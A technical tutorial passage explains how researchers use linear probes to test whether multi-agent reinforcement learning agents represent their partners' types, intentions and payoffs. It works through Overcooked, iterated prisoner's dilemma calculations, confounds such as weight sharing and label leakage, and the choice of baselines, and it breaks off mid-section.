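# Probing multi-agent reinforcement learning agents for representations of partners and payoffs

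## What it means to look for other agents inside a trained network

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more of them. Since one agent's reward depends on what the others do, an agent could often collect more if it kept track of who the others are, what they are about to do and what they stand to gain. This tracking may develop during training without anyone building it in, and researchers look for it by examining the numbers inside the trained network while the agent plays.

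The focal agent is the agent being examined. Every other agent in the environment is a co-player. A co-player is a partner if it shares the focal agent's interests and an opponent if their interests conflict.

### A kitchen with an unfamiliar partner

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which two agents make soup together. At each time step, the focal agent receives an observation (the kitchen's layout and the position of everything in it) and chooses an action, such as stepping left or picking up an onion. It receives a reward whenever the team delivers a soup. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each action. A neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more soup become more likely.

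In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) gave the focal agent a different partner in each episode. One partner prepares ingredients quickly and serves slowly, another does the reverse, and the focal agent can tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. The right assignment depends on the partner's speeds, which the focal agent's observations don't include. A hidden property like this, fixed for the whole episode, is called the partner's type.

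An agent cannot tell from a single snapshot of the kitchen whether its partner is slow. A partner standing still beside the pot may be slow, or may have just arrived. A network that maps only the present observation to an action cannot distinguish these cases, so the agent needs memory. A recurrent network provides memory by carrying a vector of activations, the hidden state $h_t$, from one step to the next. At each step it computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$ from the previous hidden state and the new observation $o_t$, then chooses its action from $h_t$.

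The hidden state has a fixed size (128 numbers in this kitchen) while the history keeps growing, so it has to compress the history. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example of how little this can lose. A sensor that is right 85 percent of the time reports which of two rooms contains an object. If the odds start even, one report of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85. A second raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. The agent can now forget both reports, because the current pair of probabilities contains everything in them that matters for the next decision. In the kitchen, a hidden state would have to do the same job, turning glimpses of the partner at work into probabilities that the partner is fast or slow.

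The kitchen example is simple because the co-players' policies are fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent can treat its co-players as part of the environment only under that condition. When every agent is learning at once, play that used to be good may not be good now. The environment designer's choice of observations also matters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that observations may or may not include the other agents' actions.

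### The prisoner's dilemma

The agents in the kitchen share the goal of making soup, but in some games the players' interests partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. The payoffs below are the ones that *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls "conventional", with the focal agent's payoff first in each cell.

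| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A table like this, which gives each player's reward for every combination of actions, is the game's payoff structure. If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting earns more either way, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Games with this property are social dilemmas. Researchers often use other numbers with the same ordering, such as 2, 1, 0 and −1.

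Repetition changes which strategy is best, because a co-player can respond to earlier moves. The best-known responsive strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose the focal agent plays 200 rounds, the length of the matches in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of such strategies, against a co-player that either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Constant defection earns 204 points against tit-for-tat and 200 against the defector. Constant cooperation earns 600 and 0. An agent that cooperates in the first round, then keeps cooperating if the co-player cooperated and defects if it didn't, earns 600 and 199. Compared with constant defection, telling the two types apart this way gains 396 points against tit-for-tat and loses one against the defector.

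One round is enough to tell these two co-players apart. Co-players that act partly at random take longer to identify, so the focal agent needs memory, as it does in the kitchen.

### Probes, and four things to look for

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a labelled variable from the activations of a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. In the kitchen, the researcher would run many episodes, record the focal agent's hidden states and the partner's true speed, which the simulator sets, and fit a model to predict the speed from a hidden state. The model is usually linear, so it scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers limit the probe in this way because a more powerful one might work out the partner's speed from indirect evidence in the activations, and its success would then reflect the probe's abilities more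 than the agent's representations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) calls its probes "exogenous sensors" because, by default, their outputs don't go back into the network.

A variable is decodable if a probe predicts it better than stated baselines on data kept out of the probe's training. *IRumAI* (2026) recorded 256 activations from a trained Indian rummy agent at each of its decisions in 6,000 games, then fitted one linear layer to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The probe's top thirteen guesses included 47.2 percent of the cards in the opponent's hand. This figure needs a baseline because anyone can rule out the cards lying face up on the table. Card counting, which does exactly that, scored 9.9 percentage points lower. *IRumAI* attributes the gap to information the network had picked up from the opponent's draws and discards.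 That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the agent uses this information when choosing its own cards.

Researchers have gone looking for four kinds of variable.

- **Identity or type.** Which co-player is this, how skilled is it, what strategy does it follow? The answer stays the same all episode, and the focal agent usually has to infer it from behaviour.
- **Intentions.** What is the co-player about to do, or trying to bring about? The answer can change from one moment to the next. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has an example from Overcooked: the intention to pick up an onion from the pile, a yes-or-no label that comes from the environment. The labels there train a dedicated module. A probing study would bring them in only after the agent's training was over.
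- **Past actions.** What has the co-player already done? The focal agent has often seen the answer go by, and the open question is whether its hidden state kept it.
- **Payoffs.** What does each combination of actions earn for each side? Two games can look the same on screen and still call for different behaviour, because one rewards betrayal and the other does not.

### From an outside observer to the agent's own activations

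Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. It is less clear what a machine would have to do to count as having one, and Cuzzolin (2026) complains in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that the field went for years without a formal definition. Probing avoids some of this vagueness because each probe needs a specific variable with a specific label.

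*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which made the topic prominent in deep learning, instead introduced a network called the ToMnet that observes agents moving around small grid mazes and predicts what they will do. Its character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up to summarize what the agent is generally like. Its mental-state net takes this summary and the current episode so far, and produces a second vector for the agent's present state of mind. Its prediction net takes both vectors and the current state of the maze, and outputs the agent's likely next action, the objects it will probably consume and the squares it will probably visit. The researchers trained all three parts together on many agents, then tested the ToMnet on agents it had never encountered.

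The best-known ToMnet experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child watches someone leave an object in one place. The object is moved while that person isn't looking, and the child has to say where the person believes it is. In the maze version, an agent that can see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it spots its favourite object, but must walk to a star before coming back for it. When it reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent stops heading for the old location if the swap happens in view, but otherwise goes back as though nothing had changed. Although the ToMnet sees the whole maze, including the swap, it correctly predicted that agents would mostly ignore swaps they could not see. However, its predictions reflected a less sharp boundary to the agents' vision than the real one.

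Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that the ToMnet implicitly learned that agents act on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the world, but this interpretation is debatable. To their surprise, they found the same pattern in a ToMnet that had never seen a swap during training. That could be a sign of real generality, or the network may have learned a simpler rule, that distant changes seldom affect an agent's next step, without representing anything like a belief.

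The ToMnet is a separate network trained specifically to predict agents, and it never has to act on its predictions. The agents it observed were also alone in their mazes, with no co-players to represent. Its success shows that behaviour contains enough information to characterise an agent if a network learns to extract it, but not whether an agent trained only for reward would learn to do so. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to future work to place a ToMnet inside agents that perform multi-agent tasks.

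One of their experiments comes close to probing. They gave the maze agents an extra output that reported the agent's estimate of each object's location, and they described these reports as "just a readout" of the hidden state with no causal role in the policy. But the agents learned to make these reports during training, so the labels could have shaped the hidden state, which can't happen when a probe is trained on a frozen network.

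Mon-Williams and colleagues explicitly contrasted their kitchen study with the ToMnet. Their focal agent had an ordinary recurrent network and trained on task reward alone, with no bonus or dedicated component for predicting its partner. Linear probes could still recover the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner, as expected if the network was inferring the partner's type during the episode.

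Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) continue the ToMnet line of work in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They argue that the vectors inside a ToMnet are opaque, so nobody can directly edit a belief and see which prediction changes. Their own observer has separate, labelled channels for beliefs and desires. An agent trained only for reward has no such labels, so a researcher has to find what it represents about its partner before editing it.

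### When an agent fails to cooperate

Suppose a trained agent defects every round against tit-for-tat and scores 204 points when it could have scored 600. Its hidden state may not distinguish tit-for-tat from a program that always defects. The distinction may be there, but the network's architecture may be unable to turn it into the right moves with any weights. Or suitable weights may exist, but training did not produce them.

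A network has the capacity for a behaviour if some setting of its weights produces that behaviour, regardless of how anyone would find the setting.

A behaviour is learnable if the training procedure reaches a setting of the network's weights that produces it, from its usual starting point and within its budget. A network can have the capacity for a behaviour that a given procedure almost never learns.

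Even in tiny systems, the strategies available to agents don't determine which one they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied players whose whole strategy is two numbers: the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and the probability of cooperating after it defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and constant defection is (0, 0), so every player can adopt either. In the simulations, 2,500 players repeatedly adjusted their two numbers in the direction that most improved their own average payoff. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied around the same average, it ended in a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, with payoffs close to the best the group could achieve.

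The difference comes from what the players learn from each other. In this version of the game, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by $c$ and raises the co-player's by $b$. Cooperating more therefore benefits a player only if the co-player reciprocates strongly enough, meaning that the gap between its two probabilities exceeds $c/b$. Slow learners keep their initial reciprocity for longer, and enough of it survives the early collapse of forgiveness to make cooperation worthwhile again. Neither capacity nor information can explain the difference, because the players had the same strategies available and the same information about the last move in both cases.

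In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents that spent half their episodes with randomly drawn fixed strategies and half with another learner came to cooperate. Agents that met only another learner ended in mutual defection. So did agents that trained on the mixed pool but were told the co-player's identity at the start of every episode, in the form of the exact strategy for a fixed co-player or a flag for a learner. These agents had more information than the ones that cooperated, so a lack of information doesn't explain their defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to work out whom it is facing also learns to adapt during the episode. A co-player can then push it towards cooperation, and when both agents do this, both end up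 cooperating.

Training did not obviously "fail" in the defecting runs. Defection is the best reply to a co-player that always defects, and each agent was maximising its own reward given what the other did. Strategies that sustain cooperation can also be stable in the endlessly repeated game, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes them as "notoriously hard to converge to" for self-interested learners. Researchers who make a claim about learnability therefore have to state which behaviour was wanted, and by whom.

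Large language models, which did not learn these games by playing alongside others, show a related gap. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to read three open-weight models' estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, and calculated that acting optimally on those estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Lack of information can therefore hardly be the whole problem. Probing cannot determine whether the rest is due to capacity or learnability. That requires a different kind of experiment, such as training the same network directly on the desired moves.

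## Choosing the variable and designing the environment

Before training a probe, the researcher has to choose which variable to probe for, which co-players the focal agent will meet, and what the focal agent can observe. These choices determine whether the result is meaningful, because if they are poor, a probe can score almost perfectly on an agent that doesn't track its partner.

### What makes a good target

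A variable is a good target if the current observation doesn't show it, it varies from episode to episode independently of everything else, and the best policy depends on it.

A variable that is visible in an agent's observation will probably be decodable from the network's activations, because the network computes them from the observation. A probe would then only confirm that the input reached the hidden state. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post, describes a small grid-world experiment that avoids this problem by hiding the probed variable. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and head for goals at the ends of three corridors, with a penalty for colliding. Each agent sees its own goal but not the other's, so it has to infer where the other is going from how it moves. At step zero, a probe for the other agent's goal did no better than chance,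 as expected if the goal was hidden.

Varying the target variable independently of others matters because a probe will use anything correlated with its label. Mon-Williams and colleagues sampled each partner's cooking and serving speeds independently and randomised the starting state of every episode. If fast cooks had always been slow servers, a probe could have predicted serving speed from a representation of cooking speed alone.

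Labels that lump different partners together are also risky. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a pet boarding shop. Care routine A satisfies 600 of 1,000 cat owners and routine B satisfies 500 of 1,000, yet B does better with both kittens and adult cats. This can happen if A was used mostly on kittens and kittens are easier to please. For example, A might satisfy 560 of 800 kitten owners and 40 of 200 adult-cat owners (70 and 20 percent), while B satisfies 160 of 200 and 340 of 800 (80 and 42.5 percent). A probing study that pools several kitchens can go wrong in the same way. If most of the skilled partners work in the large kitchen, a probe for skill can get a good pooled score by detecting the kitchen, even though it fails to detect skill within each one.

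The variable also has to affect reward, because training optimizes only reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran into this when setting the focal agent's speed. When the agent could act more often than every few steps, it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's properties, and when it acted less often, it struggled to learn an effective policy. They sensibly chose a speed in between, but their positive result therefore applies to a kitchen adjusted to make partners matter.

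### What is the partner's type worth?

In a small game, the researcher can calculate how much the variable matters before training anything. Suppose the focal agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Its co-player is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or an unconditional defector.

| Focal agent's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against the defector | Average |
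|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 12 |
| Pick one of these two by partner type | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 30 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 | 19.5 |

Tit-for-tat uses only the co-player's last move, yet it scores within half a point of the policy that is given the partner's type. A comparison of only the first three rows would miss this and put the value of knowing the type at 5 points, the difference between 20 and 15.

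Both of the better policies can improve by defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat, which cannot then retaliate. This earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 instead of 30, and raises the averages to 21 with the label and 20.5 without it. No policy without the label beats 20.5. Opening with cooperation loses a point against the defector, and opening with defection loses a point against tit-for-tat, because the focal agent must score zero in round two to restore cooperation. With either opening, the focal agent can tell the co-player's type after round one.

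In general, if $\theta$ is the partner's type, $p(\theta)$ its probability and $V(\pi,\theta)$ the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ against that type, the value of knowing the type from the start is

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\max_\pi V(\pi,\theta)\;-\;\max_\pi \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,V(\pi,\theta).$$

Here the difference is 21 − 20.5 = 0.5. The formula has to include policies that respond to what the co-player does. Leaving them out produced the misleading 5 points.

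*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) defines an agent as having an incentive to observe a variable if this quantity, the variable's value of information, is positive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds a test that needs only a diagram of what influences what. A variable can be valuable for a decision only if, in the diagram, it is still connected to later reward once we hold fixed the action and everything else the agent observes when deciding. The partner's type passes this test in every round, because it influences the partner's remaining moves and so the focal agent's reward. Yet from round two onwards the label is worth nothing to an agent that remembers round one, because of how these two particular strategies play, which the diagram leaves out. The diagram also doesn't show how large the value is, so we need the arithmetic to find that it is half a point.

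Another way to test whether a co-player's type matters is to look for one policy that is a best response to every co-player. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate, and calls it minimal if removing any policy would break this property. If the definition is applied to only the co-players in a study, a minimum coverage set with one policy means that the type doesn't matter. The example above needs two policies because the best opening move differs between the co-players. The type therefore matters in that example, but only very slightly, and the size of the set doesn't show how much.

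A label can also be valuable but impossible for the agent to infer. Suppose one co-player always cooperates and the other plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the focal agent first defects and then always defects. With the label, the focal agent earns 50 from the unconditional cooperator and 32 from grim trigger, an average of 41. Without it, the agent can average at most 32, whether it defects from the start (earning 50 and 14) or waits until the last round (earning 32 from both). The label is therefore worth 9 points, but the two co-players behave identically until the focal agent defects, so the agent's hidden state cannot contain the co-player's type before then. A probe's failure to find the type in those rounds would not be evidence about the network.

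It therefore helps to compute the best average for an agent that ignores its co-player as well. In the original example, the best fixed sequence of moves is nine cooperations and a defection, which averages (32 + 1)/2 = 16.5. Responding to the co-player raises this to 20.5, so training rewards keeping track of something. But that may be just the last move, and an agent that observes the last round's outcome doesn't need memory for that. A researcher who wants the agent to form a lasting impression of its partner needs co-players that take longer to recognise. Weis and colleagues, for example, used fixed strategies that each consist of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and the focal agent receives no identifier for its co-player.

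The calculation assumes that the co-players' policies stay fixed. Extra information can't lower a lone decision-maker's best achievable score, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Learning agents can do worse with more information, as Weis and colleagues' agents did when they received their co-players' identities and ended up defecting.

### When nobody can compute the best policy

In a kitchen environment, nobody can list all the policies, and intuition about what matters is unreliable. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy game in which knowing the partner's habits seems important but has no value. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob has to guess the animal from the bulb. Bobs that trained with one Alice often fail with another, because they learned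 only about the bulbs their own Alice used. But a Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random gets a perfect score with every Alice, without needing to know which one he is playing with.

When the calculation is impractical, one can train agents with and without memory and compare their scores. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 37 cooperative scenarios, with ten matched training runs for each kind of network. It also reports the conditional mutual information $I(H_t; A_t \mid O_t)$, which measures how much an agent's history helps predict its action once the current observation is known. History helped predict the action in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably improved the score in only 16.

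The 37 out of 37 comes from a lenient test. A scenario counted if the highest value of the measure across agents and training methods exceeded the average for shuffled action sequences. The gap between the two counts still suggests that trained networks routinely encode history that does not increase their reward. Tessera and colleagues recommend designing environments so that the information that matters for decisions is available only through history.

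Memory gave agents no advantage in any of the 16 Overcooked layouts that one study tested, but recurrent agents beat memoryless ones in Mon-Williams and colleagues' version of the kitchen. Researchers can therefore infer very little from the benchmark's name about whether partners matter in a given version.

Finding no performance gap between agents with and without memory is weaker evidence about whether a task requires memory than finding one. Memory brought no reliable gain in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training methods, which failed to exploit memory, so the result doesn't show that people or agents can play Hanabi well without remembering anything.

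### Co-players that are copies of the focal agent

Researchers often train a single network to control every agent, which saves computation. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma are copies of one network and have seen equivalent histories. Both then compute the same thing, so the plan to defect in the focal agent's hidden state also accurately predicts the co-player's move. A probe for the co-player's next move will succeed even if the network represents nothing about other agents.

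The agents in the corridor experiment shared their weights, which *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* concedes is a serious confound. It is subtler than in the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's goal was private and its own plan did not reveal the other's destination. But the network had learned how it moves towards each goal, and it could use that knowledge to infer where a copy of itself was going. This is arguably still a way of modelling a partner, although it may fail with one that moves differently.

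The remedy is to train each agent with its own weights and test the focal agent with co-players from other training runs, but this isn't quite enough because separately trained networks can still learn the same policy. If two agents both learn to defect in every round, each one's plan still predicts the other's move perfectly. The environment also needs situations in which the focal agent and its co-player should act differently, and the researcher should check how well the focal agent's own next action predicts the label.

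### Partners with fixed habits

Agents that train together can settle into routines so simple that they don't need to infer anything about each other. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game that seems to require agents to attend to each other. Four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and are rewarded for the accuracy of their predictions. Recurrent agents that could see their neighbours' previous moves scored 9.97, while those that received no observations still scored 8.94 because the group had settled on simple habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed-policy ones, every kind of agent scored below 5.

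Habits like these also make the labels too predictable. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, found that agents trained together to cover three landmarks each favoured one, so a probe could do well by always giving the same answer. Shuffling the agents' order in every episode removes the fixed roles. In the prediction game, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents with two partners that repeat a cycle of actions but start each episode at a random point in it. Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, so the same architecture that had earlier relied on habits could infer its partners' behaviour when habits no longer worked. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind ones failed.

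Testing the focal agent with partners it never encountered in training provides a further check. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the agent with partners that wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions and tested it with partners that wait 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, so three of the five test speeds were new. The probe also needs to be tested on partners absent from its own training data. Their probe was trained on 16 episodes with each partner and tested on four more with the same partner, so it remains unclear how well it would decode the agent's representation of a new partner.

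A focal agent that does badly with new partners may still represent them. Gessler and colleagues trained Overcooked agents in self-play, where an agent plays with itself, and then paired agents from different runs. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the mixed pairs scored 61 points lower than agents playing with themselves. When training started episodes from a wider range of situations, still without unfamiliar partners, the gap was 8 points. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it fell from 104 to 44. Much of the failure came from unfamiliar situations, so the researcher should rule out this cause before concluding that the agent lacks a model of its partner.

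### Labels that leak through the input

An observation can unintentionally identify a co-player, commonly by position. If the observation always lists co-player 1 before co-player 2, and co-player 1 always follows the same strategy, the slot number identifies that strategy. In Matiisen and colleagues' task, the order of the agents determined where each one's data appeared in the observation, which is another reason to shuffle the order in every episode.

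Some experiments include an index on purpose. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) compares prisoner's dilemma agents that receive a binary code for the opponent's identity with agents that do not. Decoding identity from the first group would be trivial, and blanking out the code at test time would not fix this, because the agents had learned with it. Agents that received the code and remembered only one past move had a mutual cooperation rate below 0.3, far from the rate without the code. An agent that is supposed to infer identity has to train without the code from the start.

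The focal agent's own information can also reveal the variable being probed. Suppose the designer assigns each of two agents one of three goals and never gives both the same one. The focal agent's goal then rules out one possibility for its partner, so a probe can be right about the partner's goal half the time instead of a third of the time, before the partner has moved. Drawing the two goals independently removes this leak.

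### When the focal agent's own behaviour gives the answer away

A successful agent treats different partners differently, so a correlation between its actions and its partner's type is hard to avoid. For example, from round two onwards, a focal agent that has learned tit-for-tat cooperates with the tit-for-tat player and defects against the defector, so its intended move matches the partner's type in every episode. A probe can then recover the type from the intended move, whether or not the agent represents what type of player its partner is.

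To separate information about the partner from information about the focal agent's own behavior, the researcher can compare episodes in which the agent took the same actions with different partners. The episodes should match in the agent's actions and current observation but differ in its earlier observations. If the full histories were identical, a recurrent network would reach the same hidden state in both episodes, and no probe could tell the partners apart.

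In the ten-round game, experimenters can keep the focal agent's network running but override its moves so that it defects in every round. Tit-for-tat then cooperates in round one and defects from then on, while the defector defects throughout. By round five, the focal agent has acted identically with both partners, and their moves have been the same since round two. If a probe can still distinguish the partner types, the hidden state must have kept some information from round one. However, an agent that normally cooperates may never have been through such a history, so its hidden state may not be typical. Overriding only a few randomly chosen moves keeps the history closer to normal but requires more episodes.

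Randomising the payoffs also weakens the link between the co-player's type and the agent's action. If mutual defection earned each player 4 instead of 1, and the agent could observe this, always defecting against tit-for-tat would earn it 41, compared with 30 for always cooperating. The agent should then defect against both co-players, so a plan to defect no longer identifies the defector. The mix still needs enough episodes with the ordinary payoffs to make the type worth tracking.

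In richer environments, researchers can look for situations that naturally recur with different partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, paired Overcooked agents with partners taken from an early, middle or late stage of training. They collected 8,000 episodes, left out the first ten steps of each, and kept only the situations that an agent had encountered more than ten times with partners of every stage. In all five kitchens, the agent's choice of action in these matched situations depended on the partner's stage more strongly than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels.

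The agents therefore did more than react to the different scenes that good and bad partners leave behind. However, the matching covered only the current situation. Some of the effect could come from the agent's own recent moves, which may also differ between weak and strong partners. Zhang and colleagues' classifier predicted the partner's stage from the agent's activations in unmatched episodes. A kitchen looks different after a hundred steps with a beginner, and a classifier can use that difference even if the agent remembers nothing about its partner.

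## Training the probe and choosing what to compare it with

A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how well a similar probe does without access to the agent's memory. Fitting a probe is easy, so most of the effort in a good study goes into the comparisons.

### From frozen agent to fitted probe

While the frozen agent plays with partners of known type, the program stores the hidden state, the observation, the agent's action and the partner's type at every time step, along with the episode and the partner's identity. If the network has several layers, each layer gets its own probe, because a variable may be readable from one layer but not another. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the three layers of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

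For a type $\theta$ with $K$ possible values, the usual probe is logistic regression. It gives each value $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations $h$ plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\theta=k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j^\top h+b_j)}.$$

With 128 activations and five possible speeds, the probe has 5 × 129 = 645 numbers to fit. Training picks the ones that minimise

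$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\theta_i\mid h_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{k}\lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the true type a low probability. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the variable is a quantity, such as the number of steps a partner waits between actions, the probe is a linear regression, $\hat y=w^\top h+b$, and the squared error replaces the first term.

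A separate probe for each time step shows when the information appears. A single probe for all steps also tests whether the hidden state stores the type in the same way throughout the episode.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained separate probes for different times $t$, but gave each one the average of all hidden states up to $t$. This average can contain information that the agent itself doesn't remember. For example, the activations of an agent with no memory might show only whether its partner is moving at the current step. Averaged over a hundred steps, they give the fraction of the time that the partner moved, which reveals its speed even though no single hidden state contains it. Some of the rise in accuracy over the episode could therefore come from the averaging. A probe that receives only the hidden state at step $t$ doesn't have this problem.

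### Holding out episodes, holding out partners

Neighbouring time steps produce nearly identical hidden states. If the researcher splits time steps randomly between training and test data, almost every test state has a near-copy in the training data, and the probe can score well just by recognising the episode. All the steps of an episode should therefore go in the same set, which is how *IRumAI* divided its rummy games. Sobotka and colleagues fitted the probe on one set of games, chose settings such as $\lambda$ on a second, and ran the final test on a third.

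Splitting the data by episode, or by random seed as Mon-Williams and colleagues did in their kitchen environment, leaves the same partners in both the training and test sets. This tests whether a probe can predict the speed of a partner from its training data in a new episode, which it could do by learning to identify each partner and memorising its speed. Splitting by partner tests whether the probe can predict the speed of a partner that was not in its training data. That requires the hidden states for different fast partners to have something in common.

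The test set can hold out a single combination of partner speeds or every partner with a given speed. Suppose it contains only the partner that waits 3 steps between cooking actions and 8 between serving actions, while other partners with a cooking wait of 3 stay in the training data. The test then shows whether the hidden state represents cooking speed in the same way when the serving speed changes. Holding out every partner with a cooking wait of 3 is a harder test, and a classifier will always fail it because it cannot predict a class that was missing from its training data. A regression probe can still pass by placing the new partners between those that wait 2 steps and those that wait 8.

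Splitting by partner also shows how small the sample is. With six partners, three fast and three slow, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "fast" and "slow" throughout doesn't change the probe's score, so the true labelling always ties with its reverse. A test that compares the true labelling with all the others therefore can't produce a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, however many episodes the researcher records.

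### Scores for unequal classes

If 90 percent of partners are slow, a probe that always predicts "slow" is 90 percent accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, is only 50 percent. Bush and colleagues had a similar problem. Their agent never steps on most squares of the board, so "never" was by far the most common label. They used macro F1, which scores each class based on its false alarms and misses, then averages the scores with equal weight.

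The choice of score can change how strong a result looks. *IRumAI*'s probe beats card counting by 9.9 points on its top thirteen guesses but by only 3.4 points on AUC, the probability that a method ranks a card the opponent holds above one the opponent doesn't hold (0.744 for the probe). Card counting is also a fairly weak baseline here. It assigns equal probability to all unseen cards and those the opponent visibly picked up, so remembering the pick-ups might account for part of the probe's lead.

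Probes that predict a quantity are usually scored with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. On held-out data it can also be negative, which means the probe did worse than guessing the mean. *SkyNet* (2026) probed two versions of a card-playing network for the player's true score advantage and got −1.062 for the standard version and −0.334 for one with extra training on hidden information. *SkyNet* interprets the less negative value as a sign of better alignment with the hidden state of the game, but because both values are negative, neither shows that the score advantage can be decoded.

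### What noise cannot rule out

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with one baseline, a probe trained on random vectors of the same size as the hidden state. These vectors contain no information about the episode, so the baseline probe can at best learn how common each speed is. Beating it therefore shows no more than beating a majority baseline, which always predicts the most common answer. The current observation might still reveal the partner's speed, or any network might have carried the same information. Their comparison between agents trained under different conditions is more informative.

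Better baselines train the same kind of probe on the agent's current observation or on its history. A probe trained on the current observation alone shows how much of the score comes from the present scene. Bush and colleagues used a baseline of this kind. A probe trained on the full history of observations and actions shows how much can be decoded from past events without the agent's own processing. A history of a hundred steps can contain thousands of numbers, and a probe that overfits them makes the agent's memory look better by comparison than it is. Strong regularisation helps, as does replacing the full history with a summary, such as the number of soups the partner has served.

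Shuffling labels between episodes checks the probing procedure for data leaks. The researcher gives each episode the label of another, randomly chosen episode and refits the probe. If the probe still beats chance on the test data, information has leaked between the training and test sets, for instance because time steps from one episode ended up in both. Shuffling the labels of individual time steps would miss this leak, because steps from the same episode would no longer share a label.

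### Why an untrained network remembers

An untrained recurrent network mixes each new observation into its hidden state, so past inputs stay there for a while without any learning. Take a single unit that halves its old value and adds the new input, $h_t=0.5\,h_{t-1}+x_t$, where $x_t$ is 1 if the partner moved and 0 if it stood still. Starting from zero, after three steps

$$h_3=0.25\,x_1+0.5\,x_2+x_3 .$$

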